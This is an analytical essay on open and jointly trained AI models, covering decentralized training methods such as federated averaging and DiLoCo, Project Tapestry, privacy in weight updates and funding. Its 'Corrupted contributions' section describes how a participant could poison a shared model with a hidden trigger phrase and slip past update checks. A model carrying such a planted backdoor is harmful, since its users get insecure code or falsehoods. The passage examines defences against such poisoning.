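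Operators also complained that they could set performance targets for a base station, but the supplier's software controlled how to meet them. Customers of closed AI models may recognise this complaint. In 2018 five operators founded the O-RAN Alliance to change this. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Alliance's interfaces let an operator install one company's control program on a network with another company's radios, provided the radios expose the necessary measurements and controls. The radio supplier doesn't have to publish its code. So far, operators have made limited use of their freedom to mix suppliers. The analyst Stefan Pongratz, in Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro*, expects open interfaces to play a major role in the coming years, but thinks networks combining several suppliers are unlikely to do so.

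Mobile networks are therefore better evidence for open standards in AI than for open weights. Chat models already share a simple interface, since they take in and return text, and services such as OpenRouter can send the same request to any of dozens of competing models. Agreed formats for connecting assistants to files, calendars and other software would make switching easier still, including between closed models.

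Standards alone would not protect a country from losing access, but owning the equipment could help, as it does in the mobile industry. An operator's Ericsson masts keep working if Ericsson stops selling to it, though the operator loses updates and repairs. A closed model licensed to run on a country's own computers could offer similar protection, as long as the licence didn't let the developer disable it remotely.

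### How models differ from software

Apache began in 1995 as a set of patches, or small corrections, to an existing web server. According to the Apache HTTP Server Project, volunteers around the world managed it, and hundreds of users contributed code, ideas and documentation. A programmer could fix one fault in an evening and send the others twenty lines of code to read. Each fix was useful by itself, and nobody had to raise money first.

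Pretraining a base model is harder to divide up. Someone has to commit a large sum to a single run before anyone knows how good the model will be. The resulting weights also can't be read and checked like code. No line in them states the capital of Peru, for example, though researchers can trace some of the model's internal workings.

Tapestry's organisers want to recreate something like Apache's process anyway. According to the AI Alliance, Dean Wampler of IBM proposed at the Paris workshop that partners submit changes to the weights, which maintainers would review, record and, if necessary, reverse. This would make clear who contributed what. But a maintainer who can't read a change has to judge it by testing the changed model, and will find only the faults the tests cover. An update that improves the model's Vietnamese might worsen its arithmetic, or make it behave oddly whenever a certain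 phrase appears. An update is also harder to reverse once other partners have trained on top of it.

The same problem affects repairs. When someone finds a security flaw in Linux, programmers locate the faulty code, correct it and publish the correction for everyone to install. A model's developer usually has to train it further and then check that nothing else has changed for the worse. Groups that have already fine-tuned the old version must then repeat their own work on the new one. The difference is partly one of degree, because plenty of people also run old software that they never update. But even the companies behind NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open models, concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. (Whether openness makes up for this by helping outsiders find faults is a separate question, taken up with the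 evidence on misuse.)

Software also lasts longer than foundation models. Linux dates from 1991, and each version keeps most of the previous version's code, so decades of contributions have accumulated. Model developers often pretrain a new generation from scratch, and a base model can look dated after a year. They can reuse their data, training programs and experience, but they have to pay for much of the expensive computing again.

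Finally, telephones become more valuable as more people have them. Frischmann calls this a direct network effect, and models have little of it. A hospital's copy of Qwen doesn't work any better when a hospital in another city has one too. Models do have indirect network effects, which come from complementary products. A popular model attracts fine-tuned versions, guides and support from chipmakers, much as a popular operating system attracts applications. This effect is probably weaker for models than for operating systems, because a program written for Windows won't run on a Mac without extra work, while a question written for one chatbot will usually work in another. This is some reason to doubt LeCun's forecast that the market will settle on one or two open platforms. It also means the world needs one shared model less than it needed one shared internet.

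### Falling costs and shared tools

Advocates have reasonable answers to several of these points, including cost. The NVIDIA letter argues that organisations can save the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use smaller, specialised ones for the rest. LeCun similarly argues that farmers in India don't need the best system in the world to ask about crop diseases, because a small model can answer them. He admits that the cost of running models must still fall by a factor of between 20 and 100 before such uses become viable.

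They can also point out that much of AI already develops the way Apache did. PyTorch, the software many laboratories use to train models, is an open-source project under the Linux Foundation, and developers of closed models benefit from it too. The letter calls for governments to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, all of which people can improve gradually and others can inspect. The analogy with open-source software is much more convincing for this supporting material than for the weights.

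LeCun's broadest reply is that open platforms will win customers without a push from governments because they are cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally. Developers already send much of their traffic to open models, which gives his argument some support. These models do some software work nearly as well as closed ones for far less money.

Whether open models win as Linux did depends on how much customers value having the most capable model. Linux on Intel chips won once it did the job about as well as Sun's machines for much less money. Open models have stayed a few months behind closed ones, and much further behind on some scientific tasks. A shop that wants help with invoices may stop caring about the difference, if it hasn't already, but a drug company might pay a great deal for a model that is six months ahead. A market with many cheap open models and a few expensive closed ones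 seems at least as likely as one where the closed models disappear.

### The printing press

At the UN, LeCun compared limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the use of the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism".

Press licensing is probably the closest historical parallel. England's Licensing of the Press Act of 1662 limited the number of master printers and required official approval before a book went to press. People could still buy books, but only those that licensed printers were willing and allowed to make. A world with only closed models would be similar in some ways, because nearly everyone could use an assistant, but a few companies, and the governments that regulate them, would decide what it could discuss. Parliament let the Act lapse in 1695, and few people today would want it back. The comparison works well as a warning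 about control over political and religious opinion.

The comparison with the printing press is less useful for the dangers that most worry critics. A press copies what somebody has already written, and readers have to work out for themselves how to use it. A model can write something new for one person's problem, answer follow-up questions, find flaws in a program and carry out a long series of steps on a computer. Countries that abolished press licensing still control explosives and dangerous pathogens because of what people can do with them. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, withholding its weights would be more like those controls than like censorship. The same reasoning would not justify withholding a model that had no such ability.

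LeCun believes that people have greatly overstated these dangers, and his comparison with printing depends on that belief. If he is right, restrictions are hard to justify even without the comparison. The history of printing doesn't make the weapons any less dangerous if he is wrong, but it is a reason to examine official warnings carefully, since censors also thought they were preventing serious harm.

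### Does infrastructure tend to become open?

LeCun's general rule is hard to test because "open" means something different in each of his examples. Anyone can change the code of Linux, whereas mobile networks are open in that anyone can read their standards, though not the code in most of their masts. Frischmann agrees that societies generally keep traditional infrastructure accessible, but he is referring to who may use a road or a telephone line. He also stresses governments' large role in providing that infrastructure, which makes the openness of roads look more like a political choice than a natural tendency.

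Windows and the iPhone's software are also clear exceptions. Both have stayed proprietary, and Windows has been the most common desktop operating system for decades. A rule based only on Linux and Apache would leave out the cases in which open software competed and lost.

The history of web servers does support a more modest expectation, that shared software can displace strong proprietary products when it is good enough, runs on cheap hardware and is backed by companies that profit from it in other ways. Governments would be unwise to assume that closed models will always dominate. But Linux never required an expense like a new pretraining run every year, so its success is weak evidence that someone will keep paying for open base models.

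For cooperation between countries, 3GPP is a better precedent than Linux or Apache. Competing companies from around the world have worked on common mobile standards through it since 1998. They have strong reasons to continue, because a common standard gives them all a larger market and lets those with essential patents collect royalties. Contributors to a free model, however, would get no royalties. The partners in a joint training project would also have to build one model together, whereas 3GPP's members only have to agree on documents before each builds its own equipment with its own money.

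## Can institutions in many countries train one model together?

Unlike the companies in 3GPP, which exchange documents, institutions that train one model together have to exchange changes to its weights, and a full set of changes can be as large as the model itself. This used to confine large training runs to single sites with very fast internal networks. Since 2023, researchers have reduced the traffic enough to make large runs possible over ordinary internet connections. In March 2026, a loose group of volunteers and companies reported training a 72-billion-weight model this way.

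Distance is therefore no longer the main obstacle to the joint model that LeCun proposes. But the largest runs of this kind still use only about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest closed models, and they train on public text. LeCun's plan depends on training with material that each region keeps to itself, which is much harder to combine.

### Why training needs fast links

Ordinary training divides the work among many groups of chips. Each group holds a copy of the model and reads its own share of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight, showing how to change that weight to improve the predictions. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change:

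θ′ = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

Here θ is the current weights, θ′ the new weights, g₁ to gₖ the gradients from the k groups, and η the step size. Every copy changes in the same way, so the result is the same as if one computer had read the whole batch. But no group can start the next step until it has the average. Inside a data centre, chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and dedicated cables make that possible.

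Suppose two universities want to train a 70-billion-weight model together over a link of 1 gigabit per second. At 16 bits per weight, a full set of changes to the weights is 140 GB, which takes about 19 minutes to send. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the machines must then wait for the changes to arrive, they are busy less than 1% of the time. A run of 100,000 steps, which needs about 12 days of computing, would last more than three and a half years.

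If the universities exchanged changes only after every 500 steps, they would compute for 83 minutes and then send for 19. Their machines would be busy 82% of the time, and the run would take 14 days. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the changes to 35 GB and the sending time to under five minutes. The machines would then be busy 95% of the time. (These figures count only sending. Receiving the merged result takes as long again if the link can't carry traffic both ways at once.)

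Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years to train at typical home upload speeds if the machines exchanged full gradients at every step.

Exchanging updates less often saves time, but it also lets the copies of the model drift apart for hundreds of steps, and it isn't obvious that anyone can merge them afterwards.

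### Federated averaging

A method for recombining them came from research on phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to improve tools such as predictive keyboards without collecting everything people typed. Their method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to a random selection of phones.
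2. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, usually for many small steps.
3. Each phone returns its new weights and keeps its data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each phone in proportion to how many training examples it has.

If phone i ends with weights θᵢ after training on nᵢ examples, and the selected phones have n examples in total, the new shared model is:

θ′ = (n₁/n) × θ₁ + (n₂/n) × θ₂ + … + (nₖ/n) × θₖ

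If the participants were an Indian institute with three million documents and an Australian one with one million, the Indian institute's weights would count for three quarters of the average. In tests on small image and text models, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than with averaging after every step.

Averaging works only if the copies of the model start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. If the two networks started from different random weights, their average did much worse than either, but if they started from the same random weights, it did better than both on the full set of digits. Switzerland therefore can't expect to get anything useful by averaging Apertus with India's national model. Partners have to agree on the same design, token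 vocabulary and starting weights before they train.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this approach to language models and to a few large sites instead of millions of phones. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Every site starts a round with the same weights θ and trains alone for H steps, typically 500, on its own text. It uses AdamW, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into changes. The sites then compare where they ended up with where they started, and average the differences:

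Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

Subtracting Δ from θ would simply give the average of the sites' weights, as in federated averaging with equal shares. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly. They got better results by treating Δ as if it were a gradient and giving it to a second, "outer" optimiser with momentum, which remembers the direction of earlier rounds. In one common form, with m as the memory, μ as the fraction of it that survives each round, and η as the outer step size, the calculation is:

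m′ = μ × m + Δ

θ′ = θ − η × (Δ + μ × m′)

For example, a single weight might start the round at 0.50. If three sites move it to 0.46, 0.44 and 0.48, the average difference is 0.04, and plain averaging would set the weight to 0.46. If earlier rounds also pushed the weight down, leaving m at 0.03, and μ is 0.9 and η is 0.7, then m′ is 0.067 and the new weight is about 0.43, which is further than any of the three sites moved it. Every site then receives the new weights, and the next round begins.

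In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million weights for 128 rounds of 500 steps, after an initial period of ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30 and exchanged data 500 times as often. Ordinary training for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

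The interval between exchanges mattered little. When the sites merged their models every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. However, the models were very small. The largest had 400 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 2-70B.

Splitting the same amount of computing across more sites also makes training less efficient. Drawing on later tests of DiLoCo, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing. On the same trend, if the ten countries in the earlier example pooled 10²⁵ operations, they would get a model about as good as a single site could train with 6 × 10²⁴. That would still be six times the computing any of them could supply alone, and about what Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5. Newer methods may reduce this inefficiency. In *SPICE* (2026), each site exchanges a small part of its weights with many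 others, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

Other researchers have reduced the traffic further. A site can send its weights in sections while it keeps training, so the link is never idle and the machines rarely wait. It can also send only the largest changes. In the 72-billion-weight run, the sites divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each, using 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 for its position. That is 896 bits per block instead of 131,072 at full precision, or 146 times less data. Each site stored most of what it had not sent and added it to its changes in the next round. In the two-university example, this would shrink the 140 GB to about 2 GB, which would take 15 seconds to send.

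### The largest runs so far

The American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, in 2024 on up to 14 groups of machines. The company used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and rounded the changes to 8 bits. Another company, Nous Research, followed in 2025 with Consilience, which has 40 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then described the largest such run and compared all three models with two trained in ordinary data centres.

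| Model | Training site | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Many, over the internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 32.7% |
| Consilience (early version) | Many, over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Many, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
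| Llama 2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.1 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

(MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the operation counts come from the rule of 6 × N × D.)

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training over the internet works. It matched K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, with slightly less computing. On some other tests, it scored lower than both K2 and Meta's Llama 2, which were trained in data centres. For example, it got 80.6% at completing everyday descriptions, and Llama 2 got 84.3%. After fine-tuning, it solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, and K2 solved 79%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in data and training recipe. Public datasets have improved since Meta trained Llama 2, which may explain some of Covenant's success. Still, if slow links had seriously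 harmed the model, better data would probably not have made up for it on so many tests.

The sites also spent little time waiting. After every 20 minutes of computing, they needed 70 seconds to exchange changes, so they were busy about 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 was a much smaller model, yet its sites waited about 8 minutes after every 38 minutes of work.

Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few universities in poor countries have. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and about 17 in an average round. Methods that split the model among machines would let smaller computers join, because no machine would have to hold all the weights. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis Research has trained a model of 7.5 billion weights this way with volunteers.

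*DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a larger model, with 107 billion weights, over a 1 gigabit per second network, as slow as the one in the universities' example.

All these runs used far less computing than frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as many operations as training Covenant-72B, and GPT-5 roughly 140 times as many, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Epoch's December 2025 review estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing of xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant falls within the range it gave for those runs. Even a small team can do more if it has access to good computers. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a project with ten full-time staff that began a run in August with about five times Covenant's computing.

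Covenant's 20 places for contributors imply at least 160 processors, which would draw roughly 160 kilowatts before cooling. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster behind Meta's recent Muse models. Meta is building that cluster on the scale of a gigawatt, thousands of times as much power.

Training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends lasted, but it doubts they will, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble enormous amounts of hardware. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had more computing power at its peak than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. In 100 days, it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the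 estimated total for training GPT-5.

That doubt applies less to governments, which could connect a few large national data centres instead of thousands of small ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run using 10 gigawatts at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. The engineering looks feasible, but someone has to buy the machines. DiLoCo, which Google invented, makes pooling possible, but large companies can use the same methods to connect their own sites, so a consortium gains no special advantage over them.

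Some later stages of training are easier to share. When developers train a model to reason, it writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the weights in favour of the better attempts. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts, and a distant computer can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 groups of machines for this, although it started from an existing model with 32 billion weights.

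### What Project Tapestry has tried

The AI Alliance calls the design of Project Tapestry "N + 1", meaning N participating institutions and one shared base model. After each round of local training, maintainers merge the institutions' changes into the base model and send it out again.

The AI Alliance describes four ways for partners to choose how much of their data to share. A partner can publish its data, or let the consortium train on it but not redistribute it. It can also train on the data locally and return only the weight changes, or use the data only for its own version of the model, which the others never see. A national archive might publish its old newspapers, return weight changes from its recent ones, and keep its police files for a private version.

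The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* will probably begin with another developer's model. Its technical website assigns one group to choose an existing open-weight base and plan a later move to the consortium's own. This is sensible for a new project, but the partners will at first inherit the other developer's choices about data and vocabulary, which joint training was supposed to change. They hope to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and won't attempt a frontier-scale one before summer 2027.

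On September 1, 2026, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) announced the first results. BharatGen, India's national model programme, and Monash University in Australia took part, along with machines in Sydney and Virginia. The four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. (They also tried to give models a cultural outlook, with results that belong to the question of what fine-tuning can change.)

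With total training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse, a much larger effect than Douillard and colleagues saw when they merged 20 times less often. The two figures may not measure the same thing. The difference may also arise because the Tapestry trial was short and had few merges to begin with, while DiLoCo's main experiment had 128, or because the Tapestry sites had less similar data. If the result holds in longer runs, partners will need to merge more often, and their machines will spend more time waiting. In the universities' example, merging every 250 steps instead of every 500 would cut the share of time their machines are busy from 82% to 69%, or from 95% to 90% with 4-bit compression.

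Unequal hardware caused another problem. The Indian site had more processors and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished processing its data first, after merging only a couple of updates from its partner. This gave the Australian site little chance to influence the Indian model. But when one site dropped out, the others continued from the last update they had, and no site waited beyond a set limit.

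Google has worked on a similar problem inside its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the requirement that all sites finish a round together. A central computer merges changes once a minimum number of sites have sent them, waits a little longer if it can do so without slowing any site, and sends returning sites the updates they missed. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, 16 independent groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink when chips failed.

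This keeps slow sites from delaying fast ones, but it doesn't give them more influence. Google's method counts each site's changes according to the formula

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

where both numbers run from the last merge. If the Indian site read four times as many tokens as the Australian one in the same number of steps, its changes would count 16 times as much and make up 94% of the merged update. The rule makes good statistical sense, because changes based on more text are more reliable. In a consortium, it would also hand most of the influence to whoever owns the most chips. DiLoCo's equal shares avoid that but let a site with very little text move the model as much as one with a great deal. The partners have to choose between the two, or find something in the middle.

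### When each site has different data

The sites that trained Covenant-72B drew their main training text from one public dataset, so their updates changed the model in roughly the same way. Tapestry's partners would have different languages, laws and subjects. Over 500 steps, a site with only Hindi court records adjusts the weights to fit those records, while a site with Australian medical notes moves some of the same weights in another direction. Averaging can then undo part of what both have learned. McMahan and colleagues warn that how well a model fits one participant's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to how well it fits everyone's.

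Douillard and colleagues tested this by sorting web pages into eight groups of similar text and giving one group to each site. The model learned more slowly at first, but it finished with a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.08 when each site had a random mixture. That is encouraging, but all the text came from one collection of English web pages, and sites with different languages and alphabets would be a much harder test.

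Partners could limit the conflict by merging more often, but this would add to the waiting time already described. They could also mix some common public text into every site's training. Lidin and colleagues did something similar in Covenant's final phase, using ordinary web text for about a quarter of the tokens to preserve what the model had already learned. But every token of common text leaves less computing for the local material that the partners joined to contribute.

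The shared vocabulary can also put some partners at a disadvantage. If it has few entries for Khmer, the model has to break Khmer words into many small pieces, so each sentence takes more computation to process or generate. Partners can change the vocabulary later, but every site would then have to retrain part of the model.

### Private data in weight changes

In its launch announcement for *Project Tapestry* (2026), the AI Alliance promises that no raw training data will leave a participant's site. The promise covers less than a hospital or ministry might assume, because the weight changes do leave the site, and they depend on the data.

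McMahan and colleagues give the example of a very basic language model with one weight for each word, where the weights that change show exactly which words a person typed. Updates to large modern models are harder to read, because each example affects a vast number of weights and the changes from many examples add together, but attacks are still possible. An update can't contain more information than the data behind it, but it can be a larger file. The update for a 70-billion-weight model is 140 GB, while the 20 billion tokens of Swahili text in an earlier example would take up perhaps 80 GB.

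The finished model can also reveal data. Models memorise some of their training text, particularly repeated passages. If a hospital's notes repeat a patient's name and rare diagnosis, someone might get the model to output them. Once a consortium has published the model's weights, anyone can spend as long as they like trying to extract private data.

Three American nuclear weapons laboratories, which hold highly sensitive data, have built a prototype of a federated model called Chandler, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). The laboratories share a government and a funder, however, so working together is easier for them than for institutions spread across India, Australia and the United States.

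Tapestry's technical website lists several defences for its security group to develop, including these:

- **Secure aggregation** hides each site's changes from the coordinator. Suppose two sites want to add 5 and 7 without revealing either number. They agree on a secret number, 20. One sends 25, the other sends −13, and the coordinator learns only that the total is 12. The cost is extra communication, arrangements for sites that drop out halfway, and the loss of any chance to inspect one site's contribution.
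- **Differential privacy** limits what anyone can learn about a single example. In the usual version, a site caps the effect that each example can have on the weights and then adds random noise. The AI Alliance cites this method in its account of Tapestry's plans. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but the noise makes training less efficient, and it tends to drown out rare material first. A language with few documents is exactly that kind of material.
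- **Trusted execution** runs the merging inside a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. It slows the work somewhat, and participants have to trust the chipmaker. The main suppliers are American, so a government that joined to escape dependence on the United States might not find this reassuring.

The simplest defence is to leave the most sensitive data out of the shared model and use it only in a local version. This would protect hospital records completely, as long as the hospital didn't publish its version. But the more material the partners hold back, the weaker LeCun's case for joint training becomes.

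### Corrupted contributions

A participant can also damage the shared model. It might send bad changes because of a software fault, or copy another site's changes to claim credit for work it hasn't done. A hostile participant might train the model to give false answers about a border dispute, or to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears.

Covenant-72B faced some of these risks because it let strangers join and rewarded them for their work. In each round, a checking program applied some of the submitted changes one at a time and measured whether the model's predictions improved. It also compared the improvement on each participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A participant whose changes helped more with the other text probably hadn't done its own work, and received a negative score. The program also scaled contributions by their typical size so that nobody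 could take over the model by sending enormous changes.

These checks use computing, and they also waste some. An average of 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round and the program used 16.9 of them, so nearly a third of the submitted work went unused. (Part of that was deliberate, since the organisers wanted spare participants ready to replace anyone who left.)

The checks work best against laziness and error. A patient attacker could send changes that improve the model's predictions on ordinary text and also plant the hidden phrase, and the program would score them well. Tapestry also could not copy the method exactly, because the checker needs to see the text it has assigned, and partners join Tapestry so that nobody else sees their text.

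Another common defence is to ignore changes that look very different from everyone else's, for example by taking the median of the sites' changes instead of the average. This works well when honest participants have similar data. But if nine sites train on European languages and the tenth on Khmer, the tenth site's changes will look suspicious only because its data is different, and the median will discard much of what that site has learned.

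One advantage Tapestry has over Covenant is that its partners are known institutions that can sign contracts and have reputations to lose. That should discourage fraud, but it does less to stop a hacker who breaks into a partner's computers or an intelligence agency that pressures a partner.

Protecting privacy makes all of this harder. Dean Wampler's proposal that maintainers review each partner's changes requires them to see those changes, but secure aggregation hides them. Partners could compromise by combining their changes in groups of five, say, and letting maintainers test each group's total. Maintainers who found a fault would then know only that one of five institutions had caused it, and would have to reject the work of all five or ask them to give up some privacy.

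## Who would pay for a shared model, and who would control it?

Technical checks can catch a partner that sends bad updates, but not one that sends nothing and downloads the finished model anyway. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose a model would cost $2 billion and be worth $500 million to each of ten governments. If they split the cost equally, each pays $200 million and gains $300 million. But if nine pay and publish the model, the tenth gets the same $500 million benefit without paying. No government would pay the whole $2 billion alone, so if each waits for the others, nobody builds a model that would have been worth $5 billion to the ten combined.

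A common remedy for free riding is a conditional pledge, in which each government promises its share only if the other promises cover the rest. A government whose share is essential then can't expect a model without contributing. In practice, few shares are essential, because another country or a rich foundation might fill the gap, so governments are still tempted to hold out. They would face the same temptation with every new model, perhaps once a year.

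Free-riding is less of a problem for data than for money and processor time. Cambodia won't get a model that knows Khmer law by waiting for Australia to supply the documents, so it has its own reason to contribute them. Money and processor time improve the model for everybody, so partners most want to leave those contributions to others. According to the AI Alliance, Ayah Bdeir of Current AI compared Project Tapestry at its first planning workshop to a potluck, to which each participant brings something different. The risk is that the project gets data from every partner but processors from too few.

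### What a frontier model costs

The cost of a training run depends on how many hours the chips work and what each hour costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate it as follows:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. For the Nvidia H800, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They assume utilisation of roughly 15% to 35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, the final run for Kimi K2.5 comes to about 6.4 million chip-hours, or $14 million. GPT-5 comes to about $160 million, based on Epoch AI's speculative figure for the number of operations. Both results are probably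 too low, because chips work less efficiently in the later stages of training, when the model writes long answers.

Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a frontier training run in summer 2027, two years after GPT-5, would cost about 12 times as much as GPT-5's, or $2 billion. In an earlier study, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027.

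Public records show slower growth in training costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch's database up to July 2026, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have made it about sixty times as much. The most likely explanation is missing data. The database has cost estimates for only some models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest models.

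A final training run is also only a small part of what a developer spends. The developer first pays for a long series of experiments, failed attempts and models it never releases. The table combines Denain and Wu's figures with others that Epoch AI has published on company spending, AI finances and the users of AI chips.

| Company | Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Computing for research and training | $141 million |
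| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | Computing for research and training | $216 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Computing for research and training | $5 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | All computing and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion |
| OpenAI | 2026 | All computing (commitment) | About $50 billion |

Only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. The $400 million that Current AI announced in Paris would have covered about four days of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026.

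A follower can skip many of the experiments, because it can read the leaders' papers, study their models' behaviour, or train on their outputs. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to use a larger share of their research computing for final runs. MiniMax used 23%, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai used only 12%. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are left out. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save.

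Good data can also partly make up for a smaller budget. Stanford HAI reports that careful selection and cleaning of training text let Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion weights, match xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, on several benchmarks.

A consortium willing to stay some months behind the leading models might therefore need tens or hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions. Tapestry's aim is more expensive because the AI Alliance wants a system "more performant than any other", and the project can't surpass the leading model by copying it.

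### Companies that release models for their own reasons

The free-rider problem disappears if one participant gains enough to pay the whole bill. This is how most open models have come about.

Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. At $2.25 an hour, that would cost about $70 million. Meta lost little revenue by giving the model away, as LeCun had told Fridman. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2024 that the company did so partly to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

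A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, as a closed product. It published open models again in the autumn, but developers who had relied on Llama had already learned how quickly a company's plans can change.

Nvidia has a steadier reason to support open models, because nearly everyone who trains or runs one needs chips. Its chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the platform, where developers find models from any maker. He says Nvidia has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets there. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that Nvidia could instead have used the money to pay for Z.ai's research computing for about sixty years.

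Epoch AI lists several ways Chinese laboratories can earn money from models they give away: consumer apps, paid access to models, work for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect income from cloud services and advertising. Alibaba, for example, can release Qwen and then rent out the computers that run it. Smaller companies have more trouble, because a rival host can sell access to their model without paying to train it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 therefore requires large hosts to reach an agreement with the company.

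China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Any of them could stop releasing free models if its investors lose patience or if it decides it could earn more by selling its best model exclusively. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

### Public money

Governments can pay for models that no company would find profitable, but few have done so at scale. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, academia produced one, and the rest came from partnerships and other organisations.

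A country that already owns a supercomputer may need to spend little extra to build a model, as Apertus shows. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre, whose Alps machine also serves other sciences. They trained the larger version, with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and would cost about $16 million at the same rental prices. Kimi K2.5 is still much more capable, so spending on computing isn't enough to produce a competitive model. Apertus's developers also had other priorities, including supporting many languages and respecting website owners who didn't want AI companies to use their text.

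Antoine Bosselut of EPFL drew on lessons from Apertus to advise the Tapestry partners in Paris. He told them to have a clear reason to exist beyond producing one more model, to keep expectations realistic, and to build data and testing systems that would also serve a second and third model. The last point also applies to funding, since politicians may be more willing to launch a national model than to pay for its replacement.

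India has made a larger commitment. In September 2025 its government awarded nearly 1,000 crore rupees, or about $110 million, to BharatGen, a programme to build models for text, speech and images. *Launch of BharatGen*, from India's Department of Science and Technology, promised these models as a public good. The Indian Institute of Technology Bombay leads the programme with other institutes as partners, and a not-for-profit organisation runs it. Other countries can use the results without contributing, but India still has good reasons to pay, because it gets models for languages that foreign companies neglect and becomes less dependent on those companies.

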